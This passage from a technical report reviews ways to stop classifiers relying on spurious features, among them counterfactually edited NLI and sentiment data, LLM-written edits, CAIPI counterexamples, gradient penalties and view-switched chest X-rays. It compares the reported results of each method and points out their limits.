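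Training on revised pairs also helped BERT when it was given both sentences. After training on a mix of original and revised pairs, 8,300 in total, it classified 64.6% of the pairs with revised premises correctly, compared with 44.6% after training on 8,300 original pairs. Its accuracy on original pairs fell by about four percentage points. But workers had written the revised test pairs in the same way as the revised training pairs, so this experiment could not show whether the benefit extended to other text.

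In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether the revised pairs help a model generalize. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three sets and tested it on MNLI. The sets were the 8,300 original and revised pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and only the 1,700 originals that workers had revised. Adding the revised pairs gave better results than the 1,700 originals alone, but the median score was no better than with the 8,300 ordinary pairs.

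One reason may be that minimally edited examples repeat most of the original text. The augmented set had about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size and 21,500 in the originals alone. The augmented set therefore has less variety per example, and any benefit from the contrast has to make up for that loss.

The edits even made one spurious feature more of a problem. In SNLI, negation words are associated with contradiction. Huang and colleagues tested the models by adding "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct answer. The model trained with revised pairs did worse than the other two. They suspect that the edits strengthened the association, which would happen if workers often produced contradictions by inserting a negation. The derivation requires the spurious feature to stay the same in every copy,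 and workers who keep inserting the same word break that condition.

These results are consistent with the gains for sentiment. As with rationales, what a model learns from one review carries over to others more easily than what it learns from one inference pair, and a few thousand edits cover only a small part of the ways two sentences can relate.

### What an edit costs

A fair comparison also depends on what else the same money would buy. In the pilot studies by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, workers took about five minutes to revise a film review and four to revise a sentence. They earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the whole project cost $10,778.

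According to Joshi and He, a study of question answering by Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal found that edited examples help only when they are much cheaper to produce than new ones. Studies differ on whether they are cheaper. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020) compared five ways of collecting inference pairs, including some in which annotators worked from an existing sentence. All of them took three to four minutes per prompt. Most prompts produced three pairs, so a new pair took little more than a minute, compared with four minutes for a revised sentence in the earlier pilot. The workers and instructions were different, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. However, Huang and colleagues cite a project by Gardner and others in which researchers wrote edited test examples in one to three minutes each.

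If an edit costs as much as a new example, the right comparison is between training sets of equal size, where edits give better results for sentiment but not for inference. For film reviews, new examples may cost less than edits, because the source collection already had 50,000 labelled reviews. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained BERT on 19,000 of them, and it scored 88.3% on revised reviews. Adding the 1,700 revised reviews to the training set raised this to 93.9% and left accuracy on the originals at 93.2%. They report results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp only for training sets of 3,400, so it is unclear how much of the benefit on unfamiliar text would remain if the comparison were with 19,000 ordinary reviews.

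The editing instructions affect the quality of the data as well as its cost. When annotators in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* started from an existing sentence, the strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, and no similarly strong link replaced it. Huang and colleagues suspected the opposite about the SNLI revisions.

### Edits written by language models

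Programs can also write the edits, but early ones did it badly. Kaushik and colleagues used four systems from 2017 to 2020 that reverse the sentiment of a text while trying to preserve its content. On Amazon reviews, BERT reached 83.3% with human edits and 80.0% with extra original reviews. With the automatic edits it reached between 61.8% and 78.4%, so all four systems helped less than extra original reviews did.

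Large language models follow editing instructions much better. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used them to edit SNLI pairs on a scale that would have been expensive with human workers. The first step was to find two-word phrases in the hypotheses that predict a label, using the score

log n · log [P(label | phrase) / P(label)]

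where n is the number of times the phrase occurs with the label. The score is high for phrases that are both common and strongly tied to one label. "Nobody is", for example, occurred 1,784 times in the training data, always in a contradiction.

Román Jaimes then selected pairs containing the top phrases and had gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the premise while the hypothesis stayed fixed. The prompt contained both sentences, the new label, and instructions to change as few words as possible, for instance in the subject, the action or the setting, and to write a natural sentence describing a single scene. The new scene had to make the hypothesis physically impossible if the new label was contradiction, or confirm it explicitly without simply repeating it if the label was entailment. In one rewritten premise, two boys jump on a trampoline "inside", so the label for the hypothesis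 "The boys are outside" changes from entailment to contradiction.

Two models, gpt-5-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash, checked whether each new premise made only a small change, had the correct label and sounded natural. The program discarded any edit that either model rejected. A person also reviewed examples in the evaluation set. Filtering left 14,631 edited training pairs, each matched with its original.

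The classifier was ELECTRA-Small, already trained on all of SNLI. The evaluation used 468 original pairs and their edited copies. The main measure was consistency, the share of cases in which the model classified both the original and the copy correctly.

| Further training | Accuracy on ordinary SNLI | Accuracy on originals and copies | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
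| Originals and copies only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| The same, mixed with ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Training only on the matched pairs made the model worse at ordinary pairs. Mixing in an equal number of randomly chosen SNLI pairs, redrawn for each pass through the data, avoided most of that loss (last row). A model that reads only the hypothesis scores zero on consistency because it gives the same answer to both members of a matched pair.

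The improvement is large, but the test copies came from the same language model, the same prompt and the same kind of phrase as the training copies. There was no test on MNLI or any other collection, so the result does not address Huang and colleagues' objection. The prompt may also have introduced its own pattern. None of the edits had "neutral" as the new label, so a classifier that can recognise an edited premise could rule that label out. Keeping the hypothesis fixed neutralises every cue it contains, but the method used a list of suspicious phrases to select pairs for editing, so it would miss pairs whose cues aren't on the list.

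### Repeated editing without a human

A program can also choose which words to change. Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, used reviews that discuss several aspects of a beer or hotel but have a label that rates only one. They trained a selector to pick out part of each review and a classifier to predict the label from that part alone. Beers that smell good usually taste good too, so a selector that should find comments on smell may choose comments on taste instead.

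Other networks then rewrote the selected words to fit the opposite label. For example, "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific" became a review with a negative label for smell, in which the beer smells awful but still tastes terrific. The comment on taste now occurs with both labels. If the selector chooses the taste comment by mistake, the edit breaks the association between the smell comment and the smell label, and leaves the spurious association with taste in place.

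The method can work despite some of these mistakes. Suppose that comments on smell and on taste each agree with the label 75% of the time, and that the selector picks taste instead of smell in 20% of reviews. In the combined data, smell agrees with the label in 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70% of cases, and taste in 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 50% = 55%. Smell is now the better predictor, so a new selector trained on this data is more likely to choose it. When the two are equally informative at the start, the copies help as long as the selector is right more than half the time, but when taste is less informative, the selector has to be more accurate than that.

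If the second selector is better than the first, it can make better copies for a third. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, turned this into a loop:

1. Train a selector on the original reviews.
2. Copy each review, replacing the selected sentence with one selected from a review that has the opposite label.
3. Train a new selector on the originals and copies together.
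4. Return to step 2 with the new selector, and stop when further training brings no improvement.

They measured how often the selected sentence was one that human annotators had also marked as relevant to the aspect. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Aspect | No copies | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: smell | 56.0% | 77.8% | 93.6% |
| Beer: appearance | 47.5% | 62.9% | 66.6% |
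| Beer: feel in the mouth | 23.1% | 24.7% | 37.6% |
| Hotel: location | 71.0% | 84.7% | 88.0% |
| Hotel: service | 66.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 55.8% | 53.9% | 56.0% |

The loop always finished within five rounds. It worked very well for smell but had no effect for cleanliness, and results for some aspects varied widely between runs. These figures measure whether the model used the right sentence, not whether it classified unfamiliar reviews more accurately.

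The mixed results fit the theory. For a simplified case with two features, Plyler and Chi prove that the selector's error rate falls to the level it would have without the spurious feature if there are enough examples and the first selector's error rate is below a threshold. Above the threshold, the loop makes the selector worse, and the selector settles on the spurious feature. They also assume that the relevant text predicts the label better than anything else in the training data. If snow identified wolves in a set of photographs as reliably as their build did, nothing in the data would lead the program to edit the animal rather than the snow.

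## Counterexamples that keep the label and change the wrong feature

When the training data can't establish whether the wolf or the snow determines the label, a person who sees the snow highlighted in an explanation of the model's prediction can point out that the snow is irrelevant. CAIPI turns that correction into counterexamples that keep the wolf and its label but change the background.

### One round of CAIPI

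The algorithm starts with a few labelled examples, a large pool of unlabelled ones and a limit on the number of rounds. Teso and Kersting named it after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because it uses LIME to explain predictions. A round goes as follows:

1. The program chooses an example from the pool, usually one that the current model is unsure about. For a support vector machine, this can be the example closest to the boundary between the classes.
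2. The model predicts a label.
3. LIME explains the prediction by listing up to k components, such as patches of an image or words in a document. Its answers vary because it works from random samples, so Teso and Kersting run it ten times and keep the components it lists most often.
4. A person checks the label. If it is right, they also mark any listed components that should not count.
5. For each marked component, the program makes c copies of the example, changes that component in each copy and keeps the label.
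6. The model retrains on all the labelled examples, including the new one and its copies.

If the person marks three patches and c is 5, the round adds 15 counterexamples. The program can safely give them the predicted label because it prompts the person for a correction only when the prediction is right.

There are three ways to change a component: fill it with random values, give it some other value, or copy the value from another training example of the same class. Copying is risky when the whole class shares the spurious feature. If every wolf in the collection stands in snow, a background copied from another wolf photograph will also be snow. The change must also keep the label correct. For a classifier of sudoku grids, Teso and Kersting suggest refilling the marked cells with random numbers that still fit the label.

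Early explanations can be arbitrarily bad because the model has seen few examples. They give the person plenty to correct, but they can also draw the person's attention to the wrong parts of the example. Teso and Kersting therefore suggest showing explanations only after some initial rounds.

Teso and Kersting also name three alternatives to counterexamples: the masked copies of Zaidan and colleagues, a ranking of features by importance for support vector machines, and constraints on a network's gradients. They write that these "may be more effective in practice", but they chose counterexamples because counterexamples work with any model and any method of explanation. Examples with flipped labels are not among the three alternatives, so the remark does not apply to them.

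### Why the copies remove the feature

The most direct way to stop a linear classifier from using snow is to fix its weight for snow at zero. This requires a separate weight for snow, which a deep network doesn't have. Counterexamples can produce the same result through ordinary training, as Teso and Kersting show for a classifier that separates the classes with a margin.

Let x′ and x″ be two copies of a photograph that differ only in the background. Both have the label y, so the margin condition requires

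y(w·x′ + b) ≥ 1

y(w·x″ + b) ≥ 1

The solution of a support vector machine depends only on the examples that lie exactly on the margin, where the left-hand side equals 1. If both copies lie there, their scores are equal, and subtracting one from the other gives

w·(x′ − x″) = 0

The weight vector is therefore orthogonal, or at right angles, to the difference between the copies. That difference is zero for every feature except snow, so the equation reduces to

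w₂(x′₂ − x″₂) = 0

The backgrounds differ, so the term in brackets is not zero and w₂ must be.

In the wolf and husky example from the start of the report, every wolf was in snow, so the margin condition was w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and the smallest weights were w₁ = w₂ = ½. A copy of a wolf photograph with the snow removed has x₂ = −1 instead of 1, which adds the condition w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. A husky in snow, which used to score zero, now scores −1 and gets the correct label.

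The result depends on the edit removing enough of the snow. Suppose it removes less than half, so that x₂ in the copy has a value t between 0 and 1. The copy then requires w₁ + t·w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights are

w₁ = 1/(1 + t²)

w₂ = t/(1 + t²)

If three quarters of the snow remains, t is ½ and the weights are 0.8 and 0.4, so snow keeps most of its earlier weight of ½. The original photograph now scores 1.2, which is beyond the margin, so the two scores no longer have to be equal.

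### Grey squares on clothing

Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of clothing in ten categories. They added a small square to a corner of each image, as Ross and colleagues had done with handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the category only in the training images. A program then added one, three or five copies of every training image, with random values in the square. The classifier was a simple neural network. The last column gives the result for the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

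| | No correction | 1 copy | 3 copies | 5 copies | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 97.8% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| Test accuracy | 48.2% | 82.1% | 85.1% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The first copy produced nearly all of the improvement. The square still reveals the category in half of the training examples with one copy per image, and in one out of six with five copies, which would explain why the extra copies helped a little more. Training accuracy fell, as expected when a network can no longer rely on the square. Five copies and the gradient penalty differ by only half a percentage point, too little to rank the two methods without knowing how much the results vary between runs.

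This tested only the counterexample part of the procedure. The program knew the location of every square and marked each one in full, and there were no rounds of questions and answers. Adding five copies of each image also made the training set six times as large.

### Two rules that fit the same images

In a second test, Teso and Kersting used images in which the labels alone could not identify the correct rule. Each image was a grid of 5 by 5 pixels in four possible colours. There were two candidate rules for a positive label:

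- The four corner pixels all have the same colour.
- The three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours.

Every image in the collection satisfied both rules or neither. Teso and Kersting treated each rule in turn as the correct one, and a simulated annotator marked any pixel that appeared in an explanation but wasn't used by the rule. The program made counterexamples by changing the marked pixels to every other colour consistent with the label.

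The classifiers were two kinds of support vector machine. Each of their 300 features indicated whether a particular pair of pixels had the same colour. The ordinary kind keeps the sum of the squared weights small and tends to spread weight over many features. The sparse kind keeps the sum of the absolute weights small, which sets many of them to zero. To see what each classifier had learned, Teso and Kersting measured how much of its weight vector matched the ideal weights for each rule.

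Without corrections, the sparse classifier tended to learn the top-row rule, which needs fewer features. Corrections favouring the corner rule moved it towards that rule, and corrections favouring the top-row rule made it learn that rule faster. The ordinary classifier had trouble learning either rule, and counterexamples hardly affected it.

Teso and Kersting conclude that corrections work only if the model can represent the intended rule clearly. The ordinary classifier could represent both rules, but its penalty on squared weights let it keep using a mixture of them. The small size of the corrections may also have contributed, because each explanation listed only three or four pixels and a round could therefore correct only a small part of a rule spread over hundreds of pixel pairs.

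### Penalising the gradient

Developers who can compute a model's gradients don't need to make copies. The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel measures how much the output changes when that pixel changes very slightly. Ross and colleagues penalise large gradients wherever a person has marked the input as irrelevant. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- **Wrong answers:** −Σₙ log pₙ, where pₙ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example n.
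- **Wrong reasons:** λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · g_nd)², where g_nd is the gradient for feature d of example n. It is the derivative of the summed log probabilities of all the classes. A_nd is 1 if a person marked the feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise.
- **Large weights:** λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ², where the θᵢ are the network's weights.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. According to Schramowski and colleagues, Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms are similar in size.

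In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to snow is simply w₂. If the penalty acts on that score, the learner minimises w₁² + w₂² + λw₂² subject to w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, which gives

w₁ = (1 + λ)/(2 + λ)

w₂ = 1/(2 + λ)

Without the penalty, both weights are ½. With λ = 8, the weight on snow falls to 0.1 and the other rises to 0.9, so the penalty reduces the weight on snow but never brings it to zero. A thorough counterexample does, but making one requires being able to paint the snow out of the image.

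Gradients also describe only very small changes. A network may ignore a slight change in the shade of the snow but change its answer when the snow disappears. Counterexamples train the network on the large change.

Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty to photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection in which many pictures of horses have a source tag in the lower left corner. A network trained without the penalty relied on the tag to recognise horses. After training with the penalty, the explanations no longer highlighted the tag, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Accuracy probably fell partly because the test pictures came from the same collection, where the tag was still a useful clue.

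### Six methods on the same data

Each of these methods came with its own experiments, which made them hard to compare. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) tested six of them on the same images of digits and clothing with grey squares. They trained each network five times, and a program supplied a correction for every training image.

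| Method | What it does in training | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | nothing | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| Counterexamples | adds copies with a random square | 98.9% | 87.7% |
| Input-gradient penalty | penalises sensitivity to the square's pixels | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | penalises use of the square in a late layer of the network | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| Influence-function penalty | penalises use of the square, measured with second derivatives | 99.1% | 87.6% |
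| CDEP | penalises the square's contribution, traced through the layers | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| HINT | rewards use of the digit or garment | 96.6% | 58.2% |

Networks trained on images without squares reached 98.8% on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing. Counterexamples and the input-gradient penalty therefore recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on both datasets.

HINT did not help on the clothing images. Of the six methods, only HINT marks the relevant region instead of the irrelevant one, and a network can use the garment more while still using the square. *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Slany, 2025) cites a user study by Hagos, Curran and Namee that also found it better to mark spurious features than relevant ones.

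Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the square the networks' explanations still highlighted. On the clothing images, the input-gradient penalty reduced this share from 25% to zero when measured with input gradients, but only from 58% to 27% when measured with LIME. With counterexamples, the share was 8% by input gradients and 31% by LIME. A method that trains on one kind of explanation will look best when judged by the same kind, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the network ignores the square.

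The third collection, ISIC 2019, was more realistic. It contains photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches beside the lesion. After Friedrich and colleagues removed the pictures with patches from the test set, no method improved on the uncorrected network's accuracy of 88.4%. They suggest the pictures contain other spurious features. Explanations from a network trained with the input-gradient penalty pointed to one of these, the dark corners of some photographs.

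Friedrich and colleagues conclude that corrections improved the explanations for the skin lesions even though accuracy stayed the same. Their figures support this for some correction methods but barely for counterexamples. With counterexamples, the share of the patch highlighted went from 33.2% to 32.7% when measured with input gradients, from 35.2% to 36.6% with Grad-CAM and from 63.6% to 61.5% with LIME. The success of counterexamples on artificial squares may therefore not carry over to medical photographs.

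Counterexamples also needed more corrections than the other methods. When Friedrich and colleagues supplied corrections for only some of the images, the input-gradient penalty needed a few dozen to overcome the squares, and counterexamples needed considerably more. A few dozen altered copies make little difference among 60,000 training images that still have their original squares.

Counterexamples and the input-gradient penalty can repair a network that already relies on the spurious feature. In another test, networks trained normally for 50 passes through the data before the corrections began. Both methods restored test accuracy, but CDEP and the influence-function penalty did not.

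### Incomplete and mistaken corrections

A program that knows the position of every square makes perfect corrections, but people don't. Friedrich and colleagues simulated two kinds of imperfect correction. An incomplete one marked only the top half of the square. An arbitrary one marked a small patch at the edge of the image that contained neither the square nor the object. The table shows the change in accuracy on the clothing images, in percentage points, compared with no correction:

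| Method | Whole square marked | Top half marked | Unrelated patch marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |
| Input-gradient penalty | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Influence-function penalty | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |

Friedrich and colleagues describe incomplete corrections as nearly as good as complete ones, but incomplete counterexamples lost almost all of the benefit. The bottom half of the square kept its original shade in every copy, so it still revealed the category. The partly removed snow had a milder form of the same problem. On the digits, incomplete counterexamples did somewhat better, gaining 6.7 points compared with 20 for complete ones.

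Marking an unrelated patch should make no difference, and with counterexamples it made almost none. With CDEP it still improved accuracy by 12 points, which suggests that much of CDEP's benefit does not depend on the content of the corrections. With the influence-function penalty it made the network far worse.

None of these simulated mistakes covered the object itself. If a person wrongly marks the wolf's head as irrelevant, CAIPI produces copies with a scrambled head and the label "wolf", which teach the model to ignore a relevant feature. Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight in training when the corrections may be unreliable, but they assume perfect corrections in their experiments.

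The study by Pesenti and colleagues, in which people had six seconds per image to correct boxes around blurred faces, provides some evidence on how accurate people are. In the first of two experiments, with 359 people, the final boxes covered an average of 88% of the face in easy images and 62% in difficult ones. When the original box was in the wrong place, the average was 69%.

The order of the errors mattered much less than the difficulty of the images. The classifier's boxes were right 60% of the time overall, but some participants saw most of the errors early and others saw most of them late. Average coverage was about 76% in both cases. People who saw most of the errors early were slightly less likely to accept a misplaced box in a difficult image. After correction, their boxes overlapped the classifier's by 19% on average, compared with 24% for people who saw most of the errors late.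 In the second experiment, participants believed that the classifier had been updated between two sessions, and how well it did in the first session had no significant effect on how much they agreed with it in the second.

Nobody trained a model on these corrections, and the participants were locating a relevant region, not a spurious one. Still, if people cover only two thirds of a spurious region, the uncovered third could matter a lot for counterexamples. Marking a generous area around the region would reduce that risk, as long as it doesn't include part of the object.

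### Whether more copies are better

Slany's doctoral thesis extends CAIPI to tabular data, for instance by randomising a protected attribute such as sex so that a credit risk model relies on it less. Slany disputes the suggestion from the clothing experiment that adding more counterexamples can only help. There must be a limit, because as the number of counterexamples grows without end, the original data become a negligible part of the training set and the model forgets what it learned from them.

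Slany's main theoretical result concerns random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. An established upper bound on a forest's error is

ρ(1 − s²)/s²

where ρ is the average correlation between the trees and s is their strength, a measure of how reliably they predict the correct label. The bound is low when the trees are accurate and make different mistakes. Slany proves that counterexamples never make a tree less likely to split the data on a relevant feature, but that they may still fail to lower the bound. They don't make the trees more different from one another, because all the copies repeat the same relevant features. They make the trees stronger only if the example they come from is similar enough to the rest of the data.

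The proof assumes that irrelevant features are unrelated to the label. Slany acknowledges that well-known cases of spurious features violate this assumption, and those are the cases CAIPI is meant to handle. So the result is a reason to be cautious about unusual examples, but it doesn't show how often counterexamples fail against a real spurious feature.

The theory led Slany to propose a filter. If the median distance between the chosen example and the others exceeds a threshold, the program makes no counterexamples from it. Otherwise it makes five. Slany tested the filter on four collections of tabular data, with labels generated by formulas so that the relevant features were known. Each forest went through 100 rounds of CAIPI, and the table gives the lowest error rates reached during training, averaged over five runs:

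| Counterexamples per correction | Credit data, false positives | Heart disease data, false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 5, with the filter | 6.7% | 6.8% |

More counterexamples reduced the false negatives for heart disease but not the false positives for credit. The filter gave the lowest rate in both columns, but this is weak evidence that it helps. The rates varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points for the filtered heart disease result, and Slany tried ten thresholds on each collection and kept the best. On a collection of income data, the filtered forests had exactly the same error rates as forests trained without counterexamples, so the filter probably rejected nearly all the counterexamples.

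With too few counterexamples, a person's corrections can carry too little weight in the training data to affect the model's later predictions, which Slany calls "catastrophic feedback forgetting". Random values can also produce counterexamples that would never occur in practice, and some of Slany's versions of CAIPI use generative models to make more plausible ones.

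## Using generative models to find and vary a suspect feature

CAIPI needs a person to notice the snow in an explanation and a program to change the snow without changing the wolf. Systems published in 2026 use generative models for parts of this work. A language model can suggest features that nobody had thought to check, and text and image generators can change a named feature more naturally than replacing it with random values does.

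### Suspicions written as programs

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for spurious features in text without a predefined list of suspects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, reads training examples in batches of 40 with the labels removed. For each batch, it suggests up to five surface patterns that should not matter to the task and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. For negation, for instance, the code checks for "not", "never", "no" and similar words. The same code can then count the pattern in the data, confirm that an edit has removed it, and sort examples into groups.

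GPT-4o suggested 625 patterns from 5,000 sentence pairs in MNLI, the natural language inference collection. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The pipeline then tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, and repeats the test on held-out data. It requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5, where the odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. It keeps the ten patterns that score best on strength, frequency and precision.

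The MNLI patterns, with their associated labels, included many words shared by the premise and hypothesis (entailment), negation in the hypothesis (contradiction) and a hypothesis much longer than its premise (neutral). Researchers already knew about the first two, so finding them again is mainly a check on the method.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns contained words for racial, religious or sexual minorities and other social groups. Together they covered six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked, all except "male" and "female".

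### Does the classifier use the pattern?

A pattern can correlate with a label in the data without affecting the classifier. To test for an effect, researchers can have GPT-4o edit examples so that the pattern disappears but the label stays the same. One hypothesis was that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, they "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown", which still contradicts the premise but avoids "neither" and "no one".

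The code that detects the pattern checks that the edit removed it. Qwen3-32B, an open model from a different developer, then labels the edited pair without seeing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries the edit again with feedback. The accepted copies are counterexamples because the label does not change, although Ravuru and Srivastava call them counterfactuals.

The classifier counts as using a pattern if its removal lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a significance level of 1%. Here are five of the ten MNLI patterns:

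| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There" or "is" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | yes | no |
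| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | no | no |

In all, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. The last row is poor evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that even a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model relies on it, though the conclusion is true in general. The average change was almost as large as for negation, but the test had only 27 edited pairs, against 421 for negation. They calculate that it had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

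The sentiment experiment is more convincing. On two collections of film reviews, the search returned only patterns made of opinion words, such as "superb" and "terrible". Thirteen occurred often enough to test, and removing them had no significant effect on BERT. The edit has to preserve the review's verdict, so it must replace "superb" with other praise, which the classifier can still use. The editing stage can therefore reject a relevant feature that has passed every statistical test.

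In the toxicity data, the pipeline kept derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" as a suspect feature. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect of any pattern in that data. But an insult is often the reason a comment is toxic, so it is hard to see why a classifier should ignore it. If an edit removes the insult and leaves a milder comment, the classifier is right to become less confident, but the pipeline counts the drop as reliance on a spurious feature. GPT-4o also removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so 67 points is an upper limit on the effect of insults alone.

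A reviewer audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept their label, including 49 of the 50 toxicity edits. But only five of those 50 concerned insults, and a comment can become much less toxic without changing category.

### Repair with ordinary examples

Ravuru and Srivastava use the edited copies for testing, not training. They cite Joshi and He's finding that the benefit of edited data depends on the kind of edit, and note that edits can introduce patterns of their own. To repair the model, the code sorts real training examples by label and by whether they contain the pattern, then trains on equal numbers from each group. For example, it uses equal numbers of harmless and toxic comments that mention Muslims, so the mention no longer predicts the label.

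On CivilComments, the best repair retrained only the network's last layer on these balanced groups. The main measure, accuracy on the worst of 16 groups (one for each combination of label and identity), rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study by Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. BERT's overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

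A much simpler search, which lists the ten single words most strongly associated with a label, raised accuracy on the worst group to only 64.8% with the same repair method. All ten words were insults. But with another repair method, the simpler search did better than UNMASK, by 69.3% to 66.0%, so UNMASK's advantage depends on the repair method.

Retraining the last layer did not help with natural language inference. The most successful method for that task trained the network jointly with a small model that is given only the patterns, so that the network gains less from learning what the patterns already explain. It also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. On HANS, a test where many sentence pairs share most of their words although one does not follow from the other, BERT improved from 52.4%, which is close to chance, to 65.0%, and RoBERTa improved from 74.5% to 78.6%.

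The search can only find features that a line of code can express. It would miss a classifier's reliance on a writer's style or a text's topic, and it has no obvious equivalent for snow in a photograph.

### Switching the view of a chest X-ray

Medical records sometimes already include the suspect feature, such as whether a chest X-ray was taken from back to front or from front to back. Back to front is usual when the patient can stand, so a front-to-back image suggests that the patient was too ill to stand, and a classifier could learn to treat that view as a sign of disease. Covering part of the image would not remove this feature, because the view affects the shape of everything in it.

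Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a generator called RadCF that redraws an X-ray with a different view. It works from four recorded attributes: the view, the patient's sex and age, and whether there is an effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. With x for the image and a for its attributes, the steps are:

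1. An encoder E compresses the image into a short code, E(x).
2. A learned transformation T, run in reverse with the true attributes, turns the code into noise: u = T⁻¹(E(x), a).
3. The program changes the view in a, which gives a′, and leaves the other attributes alone.
4. The transformation runs forwards from the same noise, and a decoder D draws the result: x′ = D(T(u, a′)).

The attributes are a separate input, so the noise should hold everything else about the image, such as the patient's anatomy. Keeping the noise fixed makes x′ a picture of the same patient.

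To test whether such copies reveal a spurious feature, Xing and colleagues trained effusion classifiers on ten subsets of a public X-ray collection. In the most biased subset, 81% of the back-to-front images showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of the front-to-back ones. In the least biased, the figures were 18% and 10%. They then switched the view in every test image. The share of answers that changed rose from 11% for the least biased subset to 47% for the most biased. Flipping, shifting or recolouring the original images produced no such rise.

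On real images, the ten classifiers had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.84. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Xing and colleagues argue that such measures fail to reveal the problem. Although the AUC fell as the bias grew, which was some warning, a developer could not have learned from it that the view was to blame.

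### Training on the switched copies

Xing and colleagues next added view-switched copies to the training data and compared the result with two standard remedies. Upsampling repeats images of the rare combinations of view and disease. Ordinary augmentation adds cropped, rotated and recoloured copies. Each method doubled the size of the training set. The middle columns give the share of answers that changed when the view did:

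| Training data | Least biased | Intermediate | Most biased | AUC on real images, most biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% | 0.703 |
| Upsampling | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 0.734 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% | 0.714 |
| View-switched copies | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 0.712 |

Only the view-switched copies kept the rate low at every level of bias. Ordinary augmentation doesn't change the view, so there is no reason to expect it to help. Upsampling had few images to repeat, since the most biased selection contained just 31 front-to-back images with an effusion.

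The last column is less favourable to the view-switched copies. At the strongest bias, the classifier trained on them ranked real images no better than the others did, since the differences in AUC are small relative to the variation between training runs. Its AUC also differed by 0.071 between the two views, compared with 0.030 for the classifier trained with upsampling. Most of the evidence for the repair therefore comes from generated images.

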